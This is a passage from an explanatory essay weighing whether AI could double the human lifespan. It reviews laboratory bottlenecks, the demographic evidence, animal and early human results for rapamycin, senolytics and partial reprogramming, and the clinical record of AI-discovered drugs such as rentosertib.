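In November 2024, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, examined the laboratory side of this argument in *Levers for Biological Progress*. He deliberately left out animal testing and clinical trials and concentrated on two problems, the slowness of experiments and the complexity of cells.

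Some of the delay looks avoidable. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because researchers grow the DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh microbe, divides in under ten minutes. Faster-growing cells, or methods that don't need living cells, could save a day or two per experiment. High costs also slow research, because biologists who can't afford many experiments test fewer ideas. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, then stopped falling around 2020. At that price, the 3,000 letters that encode a protein of 1,000 amino acids cost about $300. McCarty thinks another hundredfold drop in price could be one of the best ways to speed up experiments.

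Other delays are harder to shorten. Human cells divide only about once a day. Robots are also poor at noticing what has gone wrong. McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose team took six months to find that a project was failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to detect the oily residue in the dish and identify it as abnormal.

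The biggest advance would be a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments. When McCarty wrote, biologists couldn't reliably predict whether a plant gene put into *E. coli* would make a working protein. Even in *E. coli*, the microbe they have studied most, hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes had unknown functions. In mice, deleting the important gene *Akt1* killed about 40% of the animals soon after birth and left the rest apparently normal. McCarty points out that to model such a system, researchers first need far better measurements of living cells, which means more of the slow experiments the model is supposed to replace. He thinks people could solve these problems without AI, but probably faster with it.

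Missing data was still the main obstacle in August 2026, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, worked so well because biologists had spent decades building a large, tidy database of protein structures. No such database exists for cancer. The article may overstate one limit when it says that researchers can't watch tumour cells evolve because measuring a cell's contents kills it. McCarty describes Live-seq, a technique that draws a tiny sample out of a cell and leaves it alive. But the measurements that matter most for ageing are slow, and Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

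One way round this would be a biological marker that showed within months whether a treatment was slowing ageing. Researchers would first have to prove that improving the marker makes people live longer or stay healthier, which takes a long study in people. They could find candidate markers faster by testing stored blood from people who have since died, but this could only show that a marker is associated with early death, not that a drug that improves the marker prevents early death.

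It took a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a stand-in for fractures. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding incentives and slow official procedures, not on the science. This partly helps Amodei's case, because people could choose to remove such delays. Also, once a marker is proven, every later drug of the same sort can use it. So the first treatment for ageing might take decades to prove, but the fifth might take only a year or two.

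A reader replying to Teslo at Asimov Press objected that the slowness of today's trials hardly matters in the world Amodei imagines. The reader cited John von Neumann, who never discovered a drug but helped invent the digital computer, which has since helped find many. The example does show that a brilliant mind can help medicine indirectly, but von Neumann's help took decades to arrive.

### From a century of progress to a lifespan of 150

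Even if AI compresses a century of medical progress into ten years, Amodei still has to show that a century of progress would double the human lifespan. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes him noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. He concludes that doubling it again in the compressed century, to 150, would be "on trend".

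Continuing the trend would not raise life expectancy to 150. It rose by 35 years over the last century, and another rise of that size would take it to 110. Reaching 150 would require a rise of 75 years in the next century, more than twice as large. Amodei treats the trend as a doubling that will repeat, but one doubling is no evidence that another will follow.

A bigger problem is that most of the 35 years came from fewer early deaths. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) argues that people who expect lifespans to keep growing misunderstand how lives became longer. If two in five people die in infancy and everyone else lives to 67, life expectancy at birth is about 40. If doctors save all the infants, it rises to 67, although no adult lives any longer. In reality, adults did gain some years, but maximum lifespan barely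 rose compared with life expectancy.

Amodei concedes that slowing ageing will take different treatments from those that prevented mostly childhood deaths. He answers in a footnote that any smooth trend in something complex comes from adding up very different parts, so human science would probably have found a way to continue this one. There is a precedent in rich countries, where further gains came from treating heart disease in older people once most children survived. But those later gains were smaller, and they have slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived countries. To get to 150, he also has to assume that medicine will learn to slow or reverse ageing itself, and a trend made up almost entirely of other achievements gives little reason to believe that.

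The amount of progress in a century can also vary. In a paper on AI and biomedicine, OpenAI describes a slowdown in medical breakthroughs and cites Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the cost of developing a drug doubles about every nine years. If that continued and spending stayed flat, the next century would produce only about 13 years' worth of new drugs at today's rate. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because companies have kept up the supply of new drugs by spending more. But it means that AI could compress the coming century into a decade, as predicted, and still deliver much less than the twentieth century did.

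Amodei's better evidence comes from animals and, unlike the historical trend, is about ageing. He says that existing drugs can lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by as much as 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. But many drugs that work in rodents fail in people, and the turtles show only that a vertebrate can live for two centuries, not that any treatment could make a human do so. In the passage that Tom's Guide quotes, he suggests that once people live to 150, medicine may reach escape velocity and most people now alive may live as long as they like, but he adds that there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

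## Whether human ageing can be stopped or reversed

No law of physics requires a body to age. Disorder tends to grow in an isolated system, but an animal takes in energy and can use some of it for repair. The line of cells that runs from parents to children has survived this way for more than three billion years. A woman's egg cells form before she is born, so every baby grows from a cell about as old as its mother, yet the baby starts life young.

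Some animals also live much longer than people do. Bowhead whales, which are mammals, can live for more than 200 years, and Greenland sharks probably longer. The naked mole-rat, a rodent not much bigger than a mouse, can live past 30 in captivity, while a mouse rarely reaches four. The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment of France, died at 122, according to ZME Science. Whatever keeps people below about that age is part of human biology, and other species have evolved very different lifespans.

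None of this shows that anyone can change the limit in a person who is already alive. A bowhead whale's genes have shaped how it grows and how well it repairs its DNA since conception. In 2022 Alex Cagan and colleagues counted mutations in the gut cells of 16 mammal species. Mice gained about 800 per cell each year and humans about 47. Long-lived species seem to have evolved to accumulate mutations more slowly, but that gives doctors little idea of how to slow the process in an adult, let alone how to remove existing mutations.

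### Why bodies age

Most biologists agree that damage has a lot to do with ageing. Mutations build up in DNA, proteins clump or stiffen, and some cells die without replacement. If damage is the only cause, ageing could be cured by repairing it. De Grey has argued for decades that doctors don't need to understand how the damage arises as long as they can clear it away before it does harm. But this would take many treatments, because each kind of damage needs its own and fixing one leaves the rest. Mutations are particularly hard to repair because they differ from cell to cell, so no single correction would deal with them all.

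A more hopeful account is that cells age because they lose control of their genes. Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, and chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging, called epigenetic marks, help determine which are active. These marks drift with age, so an old liver cell behaves a little less like a liver cell. According to Pharma Industrial India, the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair believes that this loss of information, rather than irreversible damage, drives ageing "in large part". If he is right, a cure could be much simpler, because the genes are mostly intact and one treatment might restore the pattern of marks in many tissues. Embryos erase and rewrite many of these marks soon after fertilisation, which gives the idea some support. But resetting the marks would not correct a mutated gene, and much of the stiffness of old arteries comes from proteins outside the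 cells.

Evolution explains why the body isn't better at either job. In the wild, predators, infections and accidents kill most animals before they grow old, so a gene that does harm only late in life barely affects how many offspring they leave, and natural selection does little to remove it. In 1957 the biologist George Williams added that selection will even favour a gene that harms an animal in old age if it helps the animal when young. He expected there to be many such genes, affecting every organ. That would also explain, without the clock that Musk imagines, why the parts of the body tend to wear out together, since an animal gains nothing from a heart that will outlast its kidneys by fifty years.

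Williams concluded that the fountain of youth was as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He wrote that "such conclusions are always disappointing", but thought they helped by steering research elsewhere (quoted in Golubev, 2018, *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?*).

He was too pessimistic, at least about worms. Biologists later found that silencing a single gene involved in insulin signalling could nearly double a worm's lifespan, and *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* credits this discovery with starting the modern field. So a body can wear out in many ways and still have a few controls that speed up or slow down most of them at once. The extent of their effect in an animal that already lives for 80 years is much less clear.

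### Rapamycin

The drug with the best record in animals is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system. It blocks a protein called mTOR, which drives cells to grow when nutrients are plentiful. With mTOR less active, cells build less and recycle more of their worn-out parts.

In 2009 a testing programme run by the US National Institute on Aging reported that rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at 20 months, already old for a mouse. Median lifespan rose by 13% in females and 9% in males. Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, counts at least twelve other groups that have since tested the drug's effect on mouse lifespan, and calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind. At a higher dose from nine months of age, median lifespan rose by 26% in females and 23% in males. The largest increase Lamming lists for rapamycin alone,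 43%, is less impressive than it looks, because the untreated males in that experiment lived only 509 days, compared with more than 700 in most of the others, and lifespan is easier to extend when something else is already shortening it.

Drugs can extend lifespan more in combination than alone. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025), in *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, gave mice rapamycin and trametinib, a cancer drug that acts on a related growth pathway. Rapamycin alone increased median lifespan by about 17%. The combination increased it by 35% in females and 27% in males, and increased maximum lifespan by 32% and 26% respectively. These results are excellent but still well short of the 50% that Amodei cites for rats.

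Results in longer-lived animals are only starting to appear. Lamming describes preliminary findings from an experiment with 66 marmosets, which are small monkeys, in which the treated animals lived about 15% longer. A trial in pet dogs had enrolled 158 by 2025 and has no results yet.

In 2005, de Grey predicted that many such drugs would add only two or three years to a human life. These drugs imitate the body's response to hunger, which probably evolved to carry animals through a famine. A famine lasts about as long for a person as for a mouse, so he expected the response to add a similar length of time to both lives, which would be a much larger share of a mouse's life. The marmoset result doesn't show whether he was right, because 15% of a marmoset's life is only a year or so. However, Lamming reports that hunger and rapamycin have very different molecular effects in mice, so the famine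 argument may not apply to rapamycin.

There is no evidence yet on whether rapamycin extends human lifespan. In *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*, Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025) gave healthy volunteers either a placebo or low weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The main outcome, fat around the organs, didn't change. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but when a trial checks many outcomes in several groups, a few are likely to improve by chance. Small studies reviewed in *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* found better responses to vaccines. An eight-week trial in people aged 70 to 95, described in *mTOR Complex 1 Content and Regulation Is Adapted to Animal Longevity*, found no improvement in thinking or physical performance.

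Rapamycin can also weaken the immune system and raise blood sugar and blood fats. Lamming traces much of this to a second mTOR complex, which the drug disrupts only at high doses over long periods, and hopes that occasional doses will avoid the problem. These side effects may matter more in people than in laboratory mice, which live in cages with few germs and seldom get clogged arteries.

### Clearing senescent cells

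Some damaged cells stop dividing but don't die. These senescent cells build up with age and release inflammatory signals that harm nearby cells. In 2016 a team at the Mayo Clinic engineered mice so that a drug would kill many of their senescent cells. Mice given the drug from the age of one had a median lifespan about a quarter longer than untreated mice.

Doctors can't engineer their patients this way, so researchers looked for ordinary drugs that would have the same effect. In a 2018 experiment, very old mice given dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, and quercetin, a plant compound, lived 36% longer from the start of treatment than untreated mice. Human trials have gone less well. In 2020 a Unity Biotechnology drug relieved arthritic knee pain no better than a placebo. In a later trial of 60 older women, dasatinib and quercetin had not reduced a marker of bone loss after 20 weeks.

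Those trials don't rule the approach out, since they tested only particular drugs against particular conditions. But senescent cells also help heal wounds, and senescence stops some damaged cells from turning into tumours. This is the kind of trade-off Williams expected, and it means a drug that removed every senescent cell might well do more harm than good.

### Partial reprogramming

The most ambitious approach is to make old cells young again. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could return an adult cell to an embryo-like state, and he shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for this work. Doing this fully inside a living animal would be disastrous, because heart cells would stop beating once they were no longer heart cells, and embryo-like cells can form tumours. Partial reprogramming means switching such genes on briefly, so that cells become younger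 but remain the same type of cell.

The first evidence that this could lengthen life came in 2016 from mice with a severe premature-ageing disease. Researchers switched on all four genes for two days a week, and the mice lived a median of 24 weeks instead of 18, according to *Reprogramming*. Normal laboratory mice live about 130 weeks, so the treated mice still died very young, and it was unclear how much the result applied to ordinary ageing.

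Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues then tried partial reprogramming in normal male mice aged 124 weeks, which they compare to people of about 77 (*Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, 2024). They used a virus to deliver three of the four genes, leaving out the one most likely to cause cancer, and switched the three on every other week with the antibiotic doxycycline. The treated mice lived another 18.5 weeks, and the untreated mice another 8.86.

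The experiment's headline figure is a 109% increase in remaining life, while median lifespan measured from birth rose about 7%, from 133 weeks to 142.5. The first figure is more relevant to someone already old, but it is large partly because the untreated mice had so little time left. By the paper's scale, in which 129 mouse weeks correspond to about 80 human years, the treatment added roughly six human years. The treated mice were also less frail, so the result cannot be dismissed entirely as a few animals lingering near death. That matters because the experiment came from Rejuvenate Bio, a company that develops such therapies.

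The genes were not very active in the brain, so a better delivery method might achieve more. Other tissues may need different doses. When researchers treated normal mice with all four genes for seven to ten months, cells looked younger mainly in the skin and kidneys, according to *Cell Reprogramming*. A short burst helps repair the heart, but longer treatment damages it.

Mice with all four reprogramming genes switched on continuously have died in as little as four days, before tumours could grow. *Organ‐Specific Dedifferentiation and Epigenetic Remodeling in In Vivo Reprogramming* attributes these deaths to gut and liver failure. Eom, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Oxidative stress drives liver failure during in vivo partial reprogramming*, found that liver cells were losing their identity and suffering chemical damage, which an antioxidant reduced. Switching the genes on for two days and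 off for five avoids these deaths in mice. Still, a treatment that rejuvenates at one dose and kills at a higher one is hard to deliver evenly throughout the body. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer biologist, gives a similar reason for doubting that anyone could hold back ageing everywhere without serious side effects.

Researchers often measure success with an epigenetic clock, which estimates a cell's age from the marks on its DNA. But the reprogramming genes act directly on those marks, so a younger reading may show only that the genes were active, not that the cell was repaired. *Current advances and future prospects of cell reprogramming in progeroid syndromes* discusses this objection. Longer survival and better eyesight are much stronger evidence than a clock reading.

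### The first people to receive it

In April 2026, an eye doctor in Glendale, California, injected a reprogramming treatment into a person for the first time. The patient, a man in his early seventies, had lost about half his field of view to advanced glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Sinclair, who helped invent the treatment, watched the injection, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The treatment, ER-100, carries the same three genes used in the mouse experiment, and they are active only while the patient takes doxycycline.

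Life Biosciences, the company running the trial, presented results from three patients in October at a meeting of American eye doctors, according to *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026). None of the three had a serious side effect in the first 56 days. Two did better on a standard test of how well they detected light across their field of view, with clear gains at 28% or more of the points tested, according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*. The company has moved on to a dose three times as high.

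These results are encouraging, but they are very weak evidence that the treatment works. There was no comparison group, and scores on this test vary between visits and tend to improve with practice. The results cover only the 56 days when patients were taking doxycycline, so they can't show whether any benefit lasts after the genes are switched off. They also can't rule out cancer, which could take years to appear. According to Veeva's listing, the researchers plan to enrol 18 people and may follow the glaucoma patients for up to five years.

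Even complete success would not settle whether human ageing can be stopped or reversed. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne, raises the doubt in *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) that, because glaucoma had injured these nerve cells, restoring them might repair an injury without making anything younger. The eye is also an unusually easy place to start, since it is small and enclosed and a failure there is unlikely to kill anyone. Life Biosciences' chief scientist told Ledford that the company is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction*, a review from September 2026, found no clinical evidence that anyone has achieved whole-body rejuvenation.

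### Replacing worn-out parts

Surgeons already replace hearts, kidneys, livers and joints. Replacement has an advantage over the other approaches because nobody has to understand why an organ wore out. Its main limits today are the shortage of donors and the need for drugs that stop the body from rejecting a transplant. Organs from genetically modified pigs might solve the shortage. In 2025 Tim Andrews, an American, lived for about nine months with a pig kidney before doctors had to remove it.

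Replacing cells is less invasive than replacing whole organs. In 2020 Lineage Cell Therapeutics announced early results from a trial of new cells placed under the retinas of people with macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Six of the seven patients who began with better eyesight improved, according to Retinal Physician.

A new heart in an 80-year-old leaves every other organ 80 years old, so replacement would end ageing only if surgeons could replace nearly every part of the body, in patients strong enough to survive the operations. The brain is the hardest part because a person who received a new one would be somebody else. The neuroscientist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing brain tissue a little at a time, so that memories and skills could spread into the new tissue, but no one has shown that this would preserve a human mind.

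### The slowdown in life expectancy

Olshansky bases his case against rapid life extension on the death records in the 2024 *Nature Aging* study, which showed gains in life expectancy slowing in most of the longest-lived populations. His team defined radical life extension as an annual rise in life expectancy of at least 0.3 years. ZME Science reports that South Korea and Hong Kong moved towards that pace in the 1990s and then slowed. The team thought no more than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100, according to InsideHook's *Have We Reached Peak Human Life Expectancy?*.

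Gains in life expectancy have slowed in rich countries because they have few early deaths left to prevent. A newborn saved from an infection may gain 80 years, so saving one or two in every hundred babies raises life expectancy at birth by a year. Americans aged 80 have 9.4 years left on average, so to add a year by saving people at that age, doctors would have to save about 11 of every 100 people born.

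Olshansky's team also calculated what radical life extension would involve. If the life expectancy of Japanese women rose by 0.3 years annually for 75 years, it would reach 110. For that to happen, 70% of women would have to live to 100 and 6% to 150, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that about one in five would live past 120. Olshansky told the magazine that his team had avoided the word "ridiculous" in the paper but hoped readers would think of it themselves.

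A life expectancy of 110 doesn't require the scenario's 150-year-olds. If a treatment gave every woman the risk of death of a woman 22.5 years younger, life expectancy would still rise to about 110, but hardly anyone would reach 150, because that would be as hard as living past 127 is now, which nobody has done. The projected number of people surviving to extreme ages depends heavily on the death rates assumed for ages at which there are almost no people to study. The scenario does show that most women would have to reach 100, and nothing in the records since 1990 suggests that countries are on the way there.

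### Why curing cancer would add only about three years

Curing cancer would not lengthen the average life in the United States by much, even though cancer causes about a fifth of deaths there. Most of the people a cure saved would be old and would die of something else before long.

Gompertz's equation gives a rough size for the effect. If a cure removes a share f of deaths at every age, the death rate becomes (1 − f) times what it was. Because the rate climbs exponentially with age, this is the same as making everyone s years younger:

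s = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / β

If β is 0.085, removing a fifth of deaths adds 0.223 / 0.085, or 2.6 years, to life expectancy. Life-table estimates are closer to three years because cancer tends to kill people somewhat younger than heart disease or dementia does.

| Share of deaths removed at every age | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8 years |
| 75% | 16 years |
| 90% | 27 years |
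| 99% | 54 years |

Curing a disease adds more years when fewer other causes of death remain. If medicine had already eliminated 60% of deaths and cancer made up half of the rest, curing it would add eight years instead of 2.6. This somewhat strengthens the case for AI, since a technology that cured many diseases at once would add many more years than the figures for single diseases suggest. If Amodei's "most major diseases" means those behind 75% to 90% of deaths, curing them would add roughly 16 to 27 years, which is far short of doubling the human lifespan.

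The formula also overstates the benefit of cures. It assumes that a patient saved from cancer is otherwise as healthy as anyone else of the same age, but the same worn-out body often produces several diseases together. A drug that modestly slowed ageing would avoid this problem by delaying all of them. If rapamycin's effect in female mice carried over to people, it would lengthen life more than curing both cancer and heart disease.

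### Medicine that has never treated ageing

Longevity researchers reasonably reply to the demographers that the people in the historical record had no treatment for ageing. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that medicine has treated diseases one at a time, which lets people live longer with their illnesses but leaves the underlying decline alone. He points out that in animals, treatments that slow ageing lengthen maximum lifespan as well as the average. He also claims that very old patients get less thorough care than younger ones, and that death certificates listing "old age" often hide undiagnosed diseases. So even ordinary medicine might be able to extend life beyond the present record of 122 years.

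This criticism of extrapolation is right, and Olshansky's conclusion allowed for treatments that markedly slow ageing. The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than about whether such treatments are coming. Mark Hayward, a University of Texas researcher who thinks life expectancy is reaching a plateau, said in ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* that a breakthrough was always possible, "but we don't have that now".

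The reply answers an objection, but it doesn't identify a treatment. The best evidence for one comes from mice, in which drugs have mostly extended lifespan by between 10% and 35%. If a gain of a third carried over fully to people, life expectancy in rich countries would rise from about 80 to a little over 105. Nobody has stopped ageing in a mouse, although mice are cheap, live for under three years, and can be given treatments far too risky for human trials.

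De Grey long ago proposed a much more convincing test. Researchers would take healthy mice of a strain that normally lives to three, start treatment only at two, and try to get them to live to five. Success would treble their remaining life at an age when much damage had already built up. No one has come close. Cano Macip and colleagues roughly doubled remaining life, but they began when the mice had about nine weeks to live, and adding nine weeks is far easier than adding two years. A treatment that could rejuvenate people would very probably pass de Grey's test in mice first, and the experiment would take about three years.

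## What AI has delivered in medicine, and how long treatments take to reach people

AI has sped up the search for new drugs, and computer design has helped produce at least one drug that works better than its main rival. No trial has shown that an AI-designed drug makes people live longer. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that none had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by July 2026. It cites a count of 117 AI-assisted drugs that had entered human trials. Sixty had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group, and only eight had finished phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. Phase 3, a larger trial to confirm the benefit, usually comes before approval.

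That count includes drugs for which AI chose both the target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on) and the drug itself, as well as drugs for which it only sped up a search that chemists would have made anyway. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its exploratory research took less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. It entered trials in January 2020, and its developers abandoned it two years later.

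### Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs

The drug developed with the most thorough use of AI so far is rentosertib, from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease, mostly of older people, that scars and stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico used its software to identify a protein called TNIK as the target and then to generate a molecule to block it.

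Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, mainly to test its safety. The table counts adverse events, which are any medical problems during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. The figures for serious events come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

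| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 | 7 |

Attention focused on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml in those on placebo. This is promising because these patients normally only get worse. But a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between the groups at about −10 ml to 250 ml, so it could just about be chance. The 60 mg result was also the best of the three doses. That group had the most serious adverse events, though in groups this small that could be chance too, and the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

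A larger trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks and announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that AI can produce a drug candidate from scratch in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, report results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030 at the earliest.

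Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take almost 11 years even if nothing went wrong. Finding the drug candidate took 18 months, a stage that the company says normally takes two and a half to four years. AI therefore saved between one and two and a half years. The remaining nine years or so are fairly typical. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) gives an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval for successful drugs.

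### Better molecules, but not yet better biology

The most widely quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs in that analysis that had completed phase 1 succeeded, compared with a historical norm of about half. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, which is about average for the industry. Both samples are very small, though the phase 1 result is harder to attribute to chance. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anything from 12% to 74%, so the phase 2 figure can't show that AI makes no difference.

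Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* infers that AI has become good at designing molecules but has not made new biological ideas less risky to pursue. Even the phase 1 advantage may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

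Newer evidence looks similar. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and analyses clinical trials, found in May that AI-assisted drugs from smaller companies did about as well in phase 2 as other drugs. Too few of the AI-assisted drugs had reached phase 3 to analyse.

There have also been clear failures. BenevolentAI's eczema drug didn't relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger, which makes software for designing drugs, stopped work on a cancer drug in August 2025 after it killed two patients. Recursion found that its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain was safe but showed little sign of working, according to Fortune (2025). The company dropped it in May 2025.

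A higher success rate in phase 1 would still be valuable. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 eventually win approval. If AI raised phase 1 success from 50% to 87.5% and changed nothing else, that share would rise to almost 14%. The same number of candidates would produce about 75% more medicines, though each would take as long to test as before. Boston Consulting Group, which carried out the 2024 analysis, reached a similar conclusion. Santoro summarises it as "positive but modest".

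All these figures lag behind the technology. A drug that finishes phase 2 this year probably came from software at least five years old, and today's models are far more capable. They may also be better at choosing targets, but most of the trials that would show this have not begun. Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs had not given a drug to a patient by mid-2026. He had expected its first trials by the end of 2025, and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

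The best evidence that computers can help design a better drug comes from psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. In a phase 3 trial, a pill called zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking a rival pill, deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). Both drugs block the same protein. Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib on Schrödinger's computing platform, according to Pharma Now, so the software seems to have helped chemists find a better molecule for a known target. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because the platform relies heavily on simulating physics. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If approved, the drug will give many people clearer skin but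 extend few lives, because psoriasis seldom kills.

### Rejuvenation proteins and automated laboratories

The AI result most directly connected with ageing came in August 2025 from OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has funded with $180 million. They used a small model trained on protein data to redesign two of the four proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. More than 30% of the model's versions of one protein, SOX2, worked better than the natural form, although they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average. In laboratory dishes, the best redesigned proteins raised stem cell markers to more than 50 times the level achieved with the natural ones. The treated cells also showed less DNA damage.

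This is strong evidence of faster discovery, because such large changes would have been hard to test with a conventional search, but it is weaker evidence of a treatment for ageing. The experiment measured how well cells became stem cells, which is useful for growing replacement tissue but must be avoided inside a patient. More powerful proteins could even make partial reprogramming harder to stop before cells become stem cells. Nobody has yet shown that these proteins make an animal live longer.

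Other AI systems now plan experiments as well as design molecules. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration. Robin read the literature, proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. It suggested ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma, and the drug helped retinal cells in a dish to clear away debris. The project took about two and a half months. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions, which Ginkgo's robots carried out, and had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%.

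Both projects sped up research, and cheaper proteins would help with one of the bottlenecks that McCarty identified. But their experiments produced results in hours or days. Finding out whether a 70-year-old lives to 90 still takes years, even with an AI that can run 36,000 reactions.

### How long it takes to prove that ageing has slowed

Suppose a drug slowed ageing by a fifth from the age of 70, so that the risk of death rose by about 8% a year instead of 10%. Such a drug would be remarkable, but even harder to test than one that halted ageing. The table shows how many people a trial would need to detect its effect on deaths, using the same rule of thumb and American death rates as before.

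| Length of trial | People needed |
|---|---|
| 5 years | about 180,000 |
| 10 years | about 14,000 |
| 15 years | about 3,000 |

Testing the drug on 40-year-olds would take much longer still, because their risk of death is only about an eighth as high. But a treatment that prevents damage would probably work best if people started it young.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting diseases as well as deaths. The best-known plan is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), which would test a cheap diabetes drug on about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 over six years. It would measure the time until each person had a heart attack, stroke, cancer, dementia or another major illness of old age, or died. Nir Barzilai, who leads the project, discussed the design with the FDA in 2015. Ten years later the trial still lacked the money to start, partly because metformin is out of patent and no company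 stands to profit from a good result. The delay was financial, not biological, and a government could have ended it for well under $100 million.

### Whether biological age tests can stand in for survival

Ageing clocks are the leading candidates for a quicker test. Some are the epigenetic clocks that researchers use to judge reprogramming, and others estimate age from proteins in the blood. The best are good predictors. The clocks in *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025) were trained on blood proteins from 43,616 British volunteers and then estimated people's ages accurately in China and the United States. People whose organs seemed old for their age were more likely to fall ill and die, even after allowing for known clinical and genetic risks.

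But grey hair also predicts death quite well, and dyeing it doesn't make people live longer. Drug developers have made the mistake of treating a predictor of disease as a cause. People with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed a drug called torcetrapib to raise it. In a trial of 15,000 patients, the drug raised HDL by 72%, but 93 of the people taking it died, compared with 59 in the other group. Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006.

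Insilico has already used ageing clocks to test rentosertib. In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Zhavoronkov applied six clocks to blood from 42 of the 71 patients and found that the patients' estimated ages had fallen. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* quotes him comparing the value of a few extra years for everyone to "more lifetimes than humanity lost in all the wars ever fought".

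The paper's reviewers were much more cautious. Some of the proteins that the clocks measure are also signs of lung fibrosis, so the patients might have seemed younger only because their lungs had improved. Each group had only about ten people, and the analysis left out anyone who had quit the trial because of severe side effects. On several clocks the improvement peaked at four weeks and had partly disappeared by twelve. The clocks also gave conflicting results, and those trained to predict death showed no benefit in the patients on 60 mg once a day, whose lungs had improved most.

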